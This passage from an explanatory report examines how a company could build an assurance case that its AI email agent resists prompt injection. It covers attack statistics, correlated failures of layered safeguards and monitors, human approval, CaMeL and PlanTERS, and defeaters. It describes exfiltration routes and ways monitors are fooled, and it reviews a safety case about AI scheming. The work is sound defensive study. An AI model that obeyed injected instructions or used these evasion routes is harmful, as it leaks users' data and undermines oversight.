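The broader surveys are older and less favourable. The Second Key Update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that injection success rates were falling, but that sophisticated attackers given 10 attempts could still bypass safeguards about half the time. The security company Aikido reproduces a chart from the 2026 edition that covers major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Most of these models remained vulnerable, and attacks on many of them succeeded within relatively few attempts.

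Ranking agents by comparing all these numbers would be a mistake, because agent evaluations differ in their tasks, threat models and reporting (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*). The company can use published figures to choose a model, but it still has to test the email agent in the configuration it intends to run.

### From a count to a limit

A simple rule approximates the calculation behind the earlier example of 230 clean attempts. If the company's testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the result supports a limit of about 2.3/*n* at 90% confidence, or 3/*n* at 95%. At 95% confidence, 300 clean attempts support a limit of 1%, and about 600 support the limit of 0.5% in the email claim.

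If one attempt succeeds, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so 600 attempts support a limit of only 0.8%. The testers would need about 950 attempts with no more than one success to support 0.5%.

If each of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 tries, as mentioned earlier, and 95% over 300.

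After 300 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one leak over the next 300 real attempts. This is why the earlier example needed roughly 13,500 clean tests to cover 300 real attempts.

### When attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. This assumption is far from true for the computer-use row in the table. Anthropic's attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have broken about nine scenarios.

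In that scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker with ten tries would have a better than even chance of at least one success. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The average of 0.54% matches neither result, and it greatly understates the risk for an owner whose agent does the kind of work in the scenario where attacks succeeded.

Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. Here *ρ* is roughly 0.07, so the 2,800 attempts are equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones. Counting scenarios instead is even more cautious, since one broken scenario out of 14 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 30% of similar scenarios being breakable.

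The browser test recorded no failures, but the limit this puts on the failure rate also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, so 3/*n* gives an upper limit of 0.23% per attempt. If the scenario is the proper unit, the limit is 2.3% of scenarios. Even that figure treats the 129 scenarios as a random sample of what users do, but Anthropic chose them. A company with a fixed testing budget will usually learn more from adding scenarios than from making more attempts in the ones it has.

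Clustering has the opposite effect on the formula for repeated tries, which then tends to overstate the risk. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios evidently resisted every try. The overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. The only safe course is to measure the attack success rate at the number of tries the claim allows for.

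Attacks on different companies aren't independent either. Anthropic notes that hidden instructions on one public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

### Why a clean record reassures less than in aviation

Once the agent is running, its owner will start to accumulate months without a known leak. Aviation relies heavily on this kind of evidence, and Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, explains why it works there, using a model by Strigini and Povyakalo. The probability that software survives *n* independent demands without failing is

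*P*(survive *n*) = *pnf* + (1 − *pnf*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

where *pnf* is the probability that the software has no faults at all, and *p* is the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have faults.

Aircraft software is scrutinised so intensely that assessors may be able to justify a *pnf* above 0.9. The chance of survival then stays above 90% however long the fleet flies, because software without faults never fails. The second term covers the possibility that the assessors were wrong. Rushby points out that we should expect one in ten aircraft types with a *pnf* of 0.9 to have faults, so the second term must not shrink to zero. A long record of flying without failures helps, because it suggests that any remaining faults rarely cause them. On worst-case assumptions, the record needs to be only about a tenth as long as the total operating life the assessors want to cover.

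A clean record also raises *pnf*, the probability that the software has no faults. If *pnf* starts at 90% and faulty software would fail once in 1,000 demands, then 3,000 demands without a failure raise *pnf* to over 99%.

Rushby applies the model to conventional software. Extending it to an agent's defences is an inference, but it seems safe because a defence that testers have already beaten certainly has faults. Its *pnf* is zero or very close to it, which leaves only the second term, and that term shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. If attempts have a success rate of 0.5% and there are 300 in a month, the chance of a month without a leak is 92% with a *pnf* of 0.9, but only 22% with a *pnf* of zero. Use without a leak can't raise a *pnf* of zero. It can only gradually lower the estimate of *p*.

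The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests in its title that an agent's defences could be good enough to escape this, based on the 129 clean scenarios. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In the same browser test, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios without the safeguards, and the safeguards let one attack through when the model behind them was Opus 4.8. The model and the safeguards both have gaps, so a high *pnf* for the whole system would need an argument that the gaps never overlap.

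Another difference from aviation is that every flight hour exercises the software, but most emails contain no attack. If only ten of the month's 20,000 messages were attacks, a clean month supports an upper limit of about 26% on the success rate, and the owner usually doesn't know whether there were ten attacks or 1,000. Failures are also harder to notice than a crash, since a leaked email may go undetected for months. *p* also changes as attackers study the defences and share what works. Rushby himself doubts that the aviation approach carries over to systems such as self-driving cars, because it depends on both the system and its surroundings being predictable. More generally, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that test results put no limit on an adversary who behaves differently after testing ends.

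### Would the result look different if the claim were false?

A good test result supports a claim only to the extent that a bad agent would have done worse. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking this with a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) ]

The fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true. The more the evidence favours the claim, the higher the logarithm.

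Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that has passed its tests. A correct system would pass with probability 98.53%, but an incorrect one would still pass with probability 33.07%, partly because the test oracle may be wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3. If testing goes ahead only when the specification scores well for testability, a sound oracle is more likely. The probabilities then become 99.45% and 13.33%, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Nearly all the improvement comes from catching more incorrect systems, since correct ones pass about as often as before.

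Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities behind the example, so how the results change with the assumptions matters more than the results themselves. The example also shows why it isn't enough to ask how probable the claim is after the test. In the first version, that probability is 99.49%, but the assumptions already implied 98.5% before the test, so passing added only about one percentage point. An assessor who started at 50% would have reached only 75% with the same test result.

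By this measure, a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent resists adaptive attackers. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had achieved such a rate. If a weak defence achieves one 90% of the time (an illustrative figure) and a strong defence always does, the ratio is 1.1, and an assessor who was 50% confident in the agent's resistance moves to 53%.

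By the same reasoning, testers can improve their evidence if they also run the test on an agent they know to be weak. If that agent passes too, the test has little value. The 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test broke Opus 4.8 81 times when it ran without safeguards. This shows that the test can detect a weak agent, but not that it would detect one whose defences fail only occasionally.

A test can separate good from bad performance on its own tasks and still reveal little about the deployment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found this problem in Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that scheming requires both great stealth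 and situational awareness (a usable understanding of its own circumstances), and that the model lacked at least one of them. Its evidence was the model's poor performance on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real abilities.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show stealth or awareness on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed the stronger claims that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment. A model might fail the tasks because it gives up too easily or handles tools badly. In real use, it might also pick up information about its situation over several sessions, which the tests didn't allow for.

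The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 awareness tasks all checked whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file before it can finish its work, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

These are judgements, and Bloomfield helped to develop the method the team applied. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put no numbers on them in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it a valuable discipline but said the outputs were not directly useful.

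An injection test is easier than DeepMind's tests because it can measure the harm itself, by recording whether the email leaves the company. But "the agent resisted these attacks in 40 test mailboxes" is a narrower claim than "fewer than five in 1,000 attempts will succeed in January". To infer the second from the first, the company has to argue that the test mailboxes resemble its own and that its testers were at least as capable as the attackers it expects.

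## Combining several imperfect defences

A single probabilistic control will rarely keep successful attacks below five in 1,000, so the company will probably give its email agent several. Suppose the agent has three layers: the model's training to disregard injected instructions, a classifier that scans incoming text, and a second language model that judges each tool call before it runs. Tested alone, each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three, which is well below the limit.

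Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the other attacks. If the layers fail independently on those, they let through another 0.05% of all attacks, and the total is about 2.05%. That is twenty times the first figure and four times the limit. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the total to 2.00%.

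Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that both miss:

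*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If both layers miss 10%, the joint rate is 1% when *ρ* is zero, 1.9% when it is 0.1 and 4.9% when it is 0.43.

An author who knows only the separate rates can't tell which of these applies, only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the best layer's. Without evidence about how the failures overlap, the author should claim only that the three layers together stop 90% of attacks, the same as one layer alone. Even that figure assumes that the layers don't interfere with each other.

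### Why layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for checks that run just before an agent's tool call. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the bad actions, but they both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Combining one of these judges with the rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of bad actions overall and 12% of those the judge had missed, so together they missed only 1.3%.

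Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. By this measure, two judges from the same vendor were worth 1.2 to 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. The three layers in the email example, with their 2% shared weakness, would be worth about 1.7.

Using judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model counted as about 1.3 layers, much the same as pairs from one vendor. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) suggests a reason: models from different makers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. If the agent's model and the classifier were both trained on the same public collection of injections, a new kind of injection may well get past both.

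Layers can also fail on the same inputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin script, which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse. Miss rates measured in English provide little evidence of how the classifiers perform on such text.

Defences can also fail together because they read the same text. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied language models that check proposed payments against records such as invoices. Every attack that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read that source. Three accurate monitors that all read the same forged invoice are therefore little better than one. Zanolini found that requiring approvals from readers of at least two sources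 was as safe as counting votes and blocked fewer correct payments.

This arrangement also has a weakness. One planted note caused so many monitors to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvers all read the same source, and the arrangement failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. Adding a rule engine, which compares fields and isn't affected by persuasive text, solved the problem for the attacks in the study.

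Some attacks are also harder to detect, whichever layers are used. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to this, depending on the method, and could not establish what caused the rest. The cause doesn't change the rate in the claim, but it affects the remedy, because replacing one judge with another won't help much if the attack is hard for all of them.

### Testing the whole stack

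Before multiplying any rates, the writer of the argument should check that each layer is placed where it can detect the attack. Darapaneni and colleagues work through an example with invented detection rates. The model alone lets through 80% of injections hidden in retrieved documents. Adding an input classifier only lowers this to 76%, because the classifier checks the user's request and not the documents. An output filter brings it down to 42%, and handing the documents to a separate model with no permissions brings it down to 4.2%. A classifier's success against malicious users is therefore almost no evidence that it will stop malicious emails.

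The best evidence for the claim is an adaptive attack on all the layers together, set up as they will be in deployment. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish this from two possible substitutes, neither of which measures what an attacker can do against the assembled system. Attacking each layer separately shows whether an attacker can get past each one to reach the same harmful goals, using a different prompt for each layer. Sending the same prompts to every layer shows whether the layers fail on the same inputs.

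One study tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak protections of its own. A separate guard model provided most of the protection, so the study also tested the other six safeguards without it. Based on their separate results, 47% of harmful goals were expected to get past all six, but 57% did when the six were attacked together. The best single safeguard of the six let through 65%, so layering lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the expected 18.

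This is partly because layers change each other's inputs. One safeguard adds an instruction to the prompt, and another runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. These interactions also caused more refusals for ordinary users. In a set of harmless requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven layers when each was tested separately, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

Some layers contributed almost nothing under attack. On 800 prompts from the attack searches, two of the seven layers blocked none, and two others blocked 7 and 30. The guard model blocked 786, but its strength depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of attacks from one search method and 19% from another that used a thirtieth of the computing effort. A miss rate for combined layers, like one for a single layer, therefore needs to be reported with a description of the attacker.

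Monitors can fail almost independently of each other. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one pair of monitors missed 190 of 344 requests, close to the 192 expected if their misses were independent. Another pair missed 163, compared with an expected 149. Only testing both pairs could show which one had correlated misses.

How well a layer performs alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. To decide whether a layer is worth having, testers can collect the attacks that got past all the others and count how many it stops. Yang did this by adding layers to each possible group of three judges. Across the four groups, the rules made 86 new catches and a fourth judge made 22. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the judges had missed. A crude blocklist that missed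 86% of bad actions on its own still added nine catches.

Yang's results don't prove that rules and judges are independent. Joint misses were rare, with 7 to 14 for most of these pairs, and formal tests could not rule out a meaningful correlation. By the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a joint miss. The study also didn't include an attacker who adapts. The rules missed 53% of bad actions in a set about cloud and infrastructure work, which they weren't written for. Yang warns that someone who has read the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough as a key unanswered question.

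### From a joint rate to residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by multiplying scores for a threat's frequency, reach, exploitability, severity and potential to spread, then dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. The paper defines effectiveness, *K*, as the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, over a fixed period. In its simulation of a warehouse robot with a fault, the controls reduce the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, which gives a *K* of 1.53.

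Karim and colleagues let authors multiply the *K* values of separate controls as an approximation, but say that overlapping controls need a joint model. In the email example, each layer has a *K* of 10 and the product is 1,000, but the shared 2% reduces the true *K* for the stack to 49. An author who used the product would understate the residual risk by a factor of about twenty.

The method shows explicitly which failure each control affects, but its parameters need a source, and this paper uses default values. Karim and colleagues say the resulting scores support only comparisons, not estimates of loss. An owner who needs a figure in pounds still has to multiply a measured joint rate by the expected number of attempts and the cost of each successful attempt.

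### Human approval as a layer

Human reviewers can miss bad actions, so a company that counts every case its classifier refers to them as a catch may understate its miss rate. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 bad actions to human review. It missed 1.4% of bad actions if every referral counts as a catch, but 9.8%, about the same as the other judges, if none does. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice. The true rate depends on the reviewers, and would be about 2.3% if they missed 10% of the referrals.

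To check whether approval is real, Hsu and colleagues propose logging how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also propose that the screen name the specific resource the action will affect. If reviewers spend two seconds on each request and never reject any, the approval step should get no credit in the assurance case. But good figures aren't enough, because a reviewer can spend a minute on a request and still miss what is wrong with it.

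A more direct test is to plant mistakes. The company occasionally inserts a proposed action that contains an important mistake, makes sure it can't take effect, and counts how often reviewers catch it. Hsu and colleagues recommend this but don't report any catch rates. A small test can't show that the miss rate is very low. Even if reviewers catch all of 30 planted mistakes, the result only supports a miss rate below about 10% at 95% confidence.

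The planted mistakes should resemble attacks that would get past the other layers. For the email agent, a message to an obviously strange address would be too easy, because the gateway blocks those. A better test would be a web request with a few lines of a confidential email encoded in the URL. The mistakes should also be rare, since reviewers who expect one every hour will probably be more alert than those who see a real attack once a year.

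A human reviewer can also fail for the same reason as the software. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of its next action, an injection that misleads the agent can also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer should see the exact recipient and content, and for a payment should check the bank details against a record that the invoice's sender can't change.

The catch rate will also change over time. Hsu and colleagues cite automation research in which people who supervised a competent system became slower and less engaged. Reviewers may therefore become less effective as the agent improves, and last year's test of them may no longer apply even if the staff are the same.

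### Limits on what a failure can do

Caps and isolation limit the damage from a different kind of error, a wrong estimate of the joint miss rate. If the payments agent faces 1,000 attempts a month and the joint miss rate is 2.05% instead of 0.1%, the expected monthly loss rises from at most £500 to about £10,000, but the agent's caps still limit the loss in any month to £300,000.

This works only if the cap applies wherever failures can combine. Hsu and colleagues point out that on a bank's shared agent platform, a compromised entry in the tool catalogue or an over-broad credential template affects every agent at once. If 50 agents each have a £10,000 daily limit, one such fault could cost £500,000 in a day. A limit on the bank account they all use would prevent that.

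Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. The company could give the email agent credentials for the general inbox only, so an injection in a customer's email can't expose the finance team's messages. It could also keep the agent away from live systems and make its changes reversible. Each of these controls supports an absolute claim or a consequence claim, provided the author checks how the company built it.

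A deterministic defence does not necessarily provide a guarantee. Yang's rules always give the same answer for the same command, but they match the command's text, and an attacker can often get the same effect with different text. A payment cap instead applies to the amount itself, however the agent arrived at it.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Some designs try to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL is the best-known example. A planner writes the task as a program using only the user's request, before the agent reads any emails or web pages. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It has no tools and can only return values in a fixed format, such as a date. A trusted interpreter runs the program, tags each value with how the agent may use it, and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call.

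An injected instruction can therefore corrupt an answer from the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. If the quarantined model can read the user's private notes, though, an injection could still make it copy them into an answer that the program then emails to the attacker. To prevent this, the tags mark the answer as private, and the interpreter refuses to send it.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that CaMeL's designers argue for its security but do not prove it. Dongol built a small formal model of the tag check and found a gap in CaMeL's normal mode. Suppose the program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so both pass the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the private notes and leak one bit of them. CaMeL's strict mode also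 tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close the gap, but Dongol has not yet verified that.

In Dongol's example, the tag check that stops the leak also blocks the honest reply. Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL assumes that tools have clear meanings. A policy can cover "send this file to this person", but it is of little use for "click here" or "press this key", which is how many browser agents work. A case that relies on CaMeL therefore needs evidence that the planner never sees untrusted text, that the interpreter checks every call, and that the tags and policies suit the task.

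### PlanTERS: what the proofs establish

Dongol's own framework, PlanTERS, provides proofs about agents that follow a fixed plan. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked all of them. The framework compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart through an injection could always also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

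The main result, the fence theorem, is that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds for every plan and every wording of the attack. For example, suppose an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and writes a summary. An injection in the email tells it to fetch a web address that contains the account number. If the monitor withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the fetch fails, but the agent can still write the summary.

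Several conditions apply:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a sequence of steps.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing messages, but not their timing. The proof also compares only runs that send him the same number of messages between reads.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.

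The company must also satisfy seven assumptions about the software around the model. In an assurance case, each would be a sideclaim with its own evidence.

| Assumption | What it requires | How an email agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't change it. | The model chooses its next step as it goes. |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. | The browser runs outside the monitor. |
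| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read. | The prompt includes previews of new emails. |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see. | The sender receives an error message. |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. | Showing a reply to the user loads an image from the attacker's server. |
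| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text. | A memory feature carries notes from old emails into the new session. |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts. | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders. |

The first row rules out many current agents, including the company's email agent if its model chooses each tool call. The proofs also exclude multi-agent systems, poisoned tool descriptions, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. They cover only leaks, not an injection that makes an agent pay the wrong person without revealing any data.

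Relative security can also permit disclosures that a reader might expect it to rule out. If a user lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar without asking for a meeting doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine request would have revealed it too. The assurance case therefore has to state separately what the plan itself discloses. It also has to show that the agent still does its job, since a monitor that refuses every call is secure by this definition.

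PlanTERS also helps find mistakes in control designs. Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Withdrawing the email tool after the agent has read an untrusted message is too late, even if the agent has not yet read the day's secrets, because an injection can still send whatever was already in its memory. A limit of one email per run fails if the injection sends that email first, which also blocks the user's own reply. Marking untrusted text and asking the model to ignore instructions in it gives no protection against a worst-case model.

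Approval has a similar weakness. If the user approves one use of the email tool, an injection can make the agent send a different message under that approval. If she approves the exact message, the agent sends only approved messages, but an attacker who can observe timing may still learn whether a secret matches one of them.

These results suggest a way to divide the email agent's work. The agent could follow a fixed plan and run summaries behind a fence, because summaries don't need the email or web tools once it has read the inbox. Replies do need the email tool, so a person would approve the exact text and recipient of each one. The proof assumes this approval is trustworthy, so the company would still have to plant mistakes to measure how often reviewers approve a message they should have stopped.

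## Finding and recording defeaters

Suppose the company's testers make 600 injection attempts against the email agent and none succeeds. A reviewer notices that every test email was in English, although one customer in eight writes in Polish. The count is correct, but it may not apply to the mail the agent receives. The reviewer's objection is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim or its support. The company needs a way to find such objections, decide what to do about each one and record the decision.

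### What a defeater can attack

| Target | Example for the email agent | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Calendar invitations arrive by email but bypass the classifier, and instructions hidden in them leak inbox content about one time in 20. | Change the agent or the claim. |
| The evidence | The program that counted leaks checked the outside mailbox but not web requests, so it may have missed some. | Correct the program and repeat the count. |
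| The inference from the evidence to the claim | The testers wrote only in English, and the classifier may be worse at Polish. | Test in Polish, or keep Polish mail away from the agent. |

If the calendar objection is true, the rate claim is false. If either of the others is true, the agent may still be as resistant as the company claims, but the company has not shown it. A reviewer can therefore raise a serious defeater without a working attack.

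*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets reviewers attach a defeater to any part of the argument. A claim under challenge counts as unsupported, which is a weaker verdict than false.

A defeater must eventually be specific enough for someone to investigate. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) compares two objections to the assurance case for a car's adaptive cruise control. The first, that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere, is too vague for an engineer to act on. An engineer can act on the second, which is that the case ignores incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives behind a particular numbered claim are incomplete.

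### From doubt to decision

In Assurance 2.0, anyone who suspects a problem starts by attaching a doubt to the part of the argument that looks wrong. "I think there's something missing here" is enough at first. The Polish objection belongs on the step from the test result to the rate claim. Until someone resolves it, the rate claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported, and the company can't treat the case as finished.

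Clarissa/ASCE, the software that supports the method, treats every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a case nobody has examined can look the same as one that has survived a hard review. The record should therefore also show who looked for defeaters and how.

Next, someone investigates the doubt by turning it into a definite statement, such as "the classifier misses more than 10% of injections written in Polish", and building a small argument for or against it. The testers could translate 200 of their attacks into Polish and count how many the classifier misses.

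If the classifier does as well in Polish as in English, the company has refuted the defeater and the original argument stands. If it does worse, the company has to change the agent or the claim. Limiting the claim to English mail would be useless if the agent still read Polish mail, because attackers could write in Polish. After making the change, the company marks the defeater as addressed and explains what was wrong, since a later reader will see the old objection beside a new argument. The company can also rewrite the defeater's argument to show why the objection no longer applies.

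The company can accept some defeaters as residual doubts. For example, if a Polish speaker had checked only 50 of the 200 translations, a few of the others might be clumsy. The company might reasonably accept that doubt if the person accountable for the agent knows about it and the record explains why it doesn't matter.

Refuting a subclaim doesn't necessarily refute the claim above it. If the classifier misses 30% of Polish injections, the agent as a whole may still meet its limit, because the model itself may resist the attacks that the classifier misses. Concluding that the agent is unsafe when the classifier fails, just because it is safe when the classifier works, is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid it by treating the higher claim as unsupported, rather than false, when a subclaim turns out to be false.

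A team may have more defeaters than it can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much they would weaken the argument, how likely they are to be true and how much work they would take to resolve.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents a trial case for RobotCorp's coding agent and lists 18 defeaters, each with a target, status and severity. By publication, the team had replaced the reasoning that one defeater attacked, and the other 17 were unresolved. One of those is that the agent may act faster than its human overseers can respond. Another is that a shared failure could affect all four properties of the code checks that one step treats as jointly sufficient. The team points out that an unresolved defeater shows where the case needs more work, not that the case will fail.

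### Defeating a defeater

A defeater is also a claim, so it can have defeaters of its own. Suppose the company's argument depends on the sideclaim that the agent can pass data out only by email or through its filtered browser. A reviewer objects that the agent could also put data in calendar invitations. The company attaches a defeater to this objection: the agent's credentials don't allow it to create invitations. As evidence, the company provides the list of permissions and a log of a refused attempt. If this reply is sound, the objection fails and the sideclaim stands.

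The reviewer may then notice that the permissions list is older than last week's software update. This is a defeater for the company's reply. Until the company produces a current list, its reply is unsupported, the calendar objection is open again and the sideclaim is unsupported too.

Each reply has to add something to the argument. If the reviewer says that the agent leaks and the company only answers that it doesn't, the disagreement is unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a reply usually attack a particular statement in the argument for the defeater.

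They give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A defeater to this argument is that any of the three might soon fail. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but this doesn't show that the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater remains open. The best response is to improve the original case by claiming that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time. The company may have the same problem with its calendar objection. If the reviewer adds that data could also leave through shared files, a reply about calendar permissions is no longer enough.

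### Building the whole case from doubts

Some engineers build the entire argument by refuting reasons for doubt, a method called eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein adapted it for assurance cases. Engineers start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason why it might be true.

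For the email agent, the starting claim would be that five or more in 1,000 injection attempts succeed. The reasons might be that the classifier is weak in some languages, the agent has an unfiltered way to send data out, or the testers were less capable than real attackers. If the author refutes every possible reason, the rate must be below five in 1,000.

Viger, who works with users of the method, argues that engineers naturally have doubts about the systems they design, and that an assurance case should acknowledge those doubts. On this view, confidence grows as engineers deal with each doubt, and the doubts they can't remove remain visible as residual risks. Engineers have used the method on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

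Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, but agree that arguing the opposite side helps to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Assurance 2.0 therefore allows both. An author who wants an eliminative argument attaches an "exact defeater", the precise negation of a claim, and tries to refute it. Unlike ordinary defeaters, which are comments on the main argument, an exact defeater is one of its steps.

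An eliminative argument needs a complete list of reasons why the claim might fail. Completeness is hard to establish for an agent under attack, because the next attack may use a method nobody has thought of. A positive argument can sometimes avoid this problem. If every message goes through the gateway and the gateway checks every recipient, the company doesn't need to list the ways an attacker might persuade the agent to write to a stranger. No such argument is available for a classifier, and a positive case based on test results also depends on the testers having tried the right attacks. It therefore makes sense to use positive arguments for deterministic controls and to search hard for reasons why probabilistic controls might fail.

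Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should make assessors more confident than they were before anyone raised it, or only restore their earlier confidence. The answer probably depends on whether the assessors had already allowed for the problem. If their confidence already reflected a worry about Polish, a good result in Polish should raise it. If nobody had thought of Polish, the objection lowers their confidence and a good result mostly restores it.

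### Which doubts may remain

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four classes. The examples below apply these classes to the email agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is too serious to accept. | Nobody has tested the classifier on attachments, which the agent reads every day. |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be. | The leak-counting program couldn't classify a test attempt, so a person had to judge it. |
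| Manageable | The minor doubts of one kind are few enough, and mild enough, to accept together. | A person judged ten of the 600 attempts. |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind don't matter. | A code checker gives hundreds of warnings about spacing in the gateway's code. |

Only negligible doubts, and minor doubts that are manageable as a group, may remain when the case is finished. The author must eliminate or reduce any significant doubt. To justify leaving a doubt in place, the author must consider how likely this judgement is to be wrong and what the worst consequence would be.

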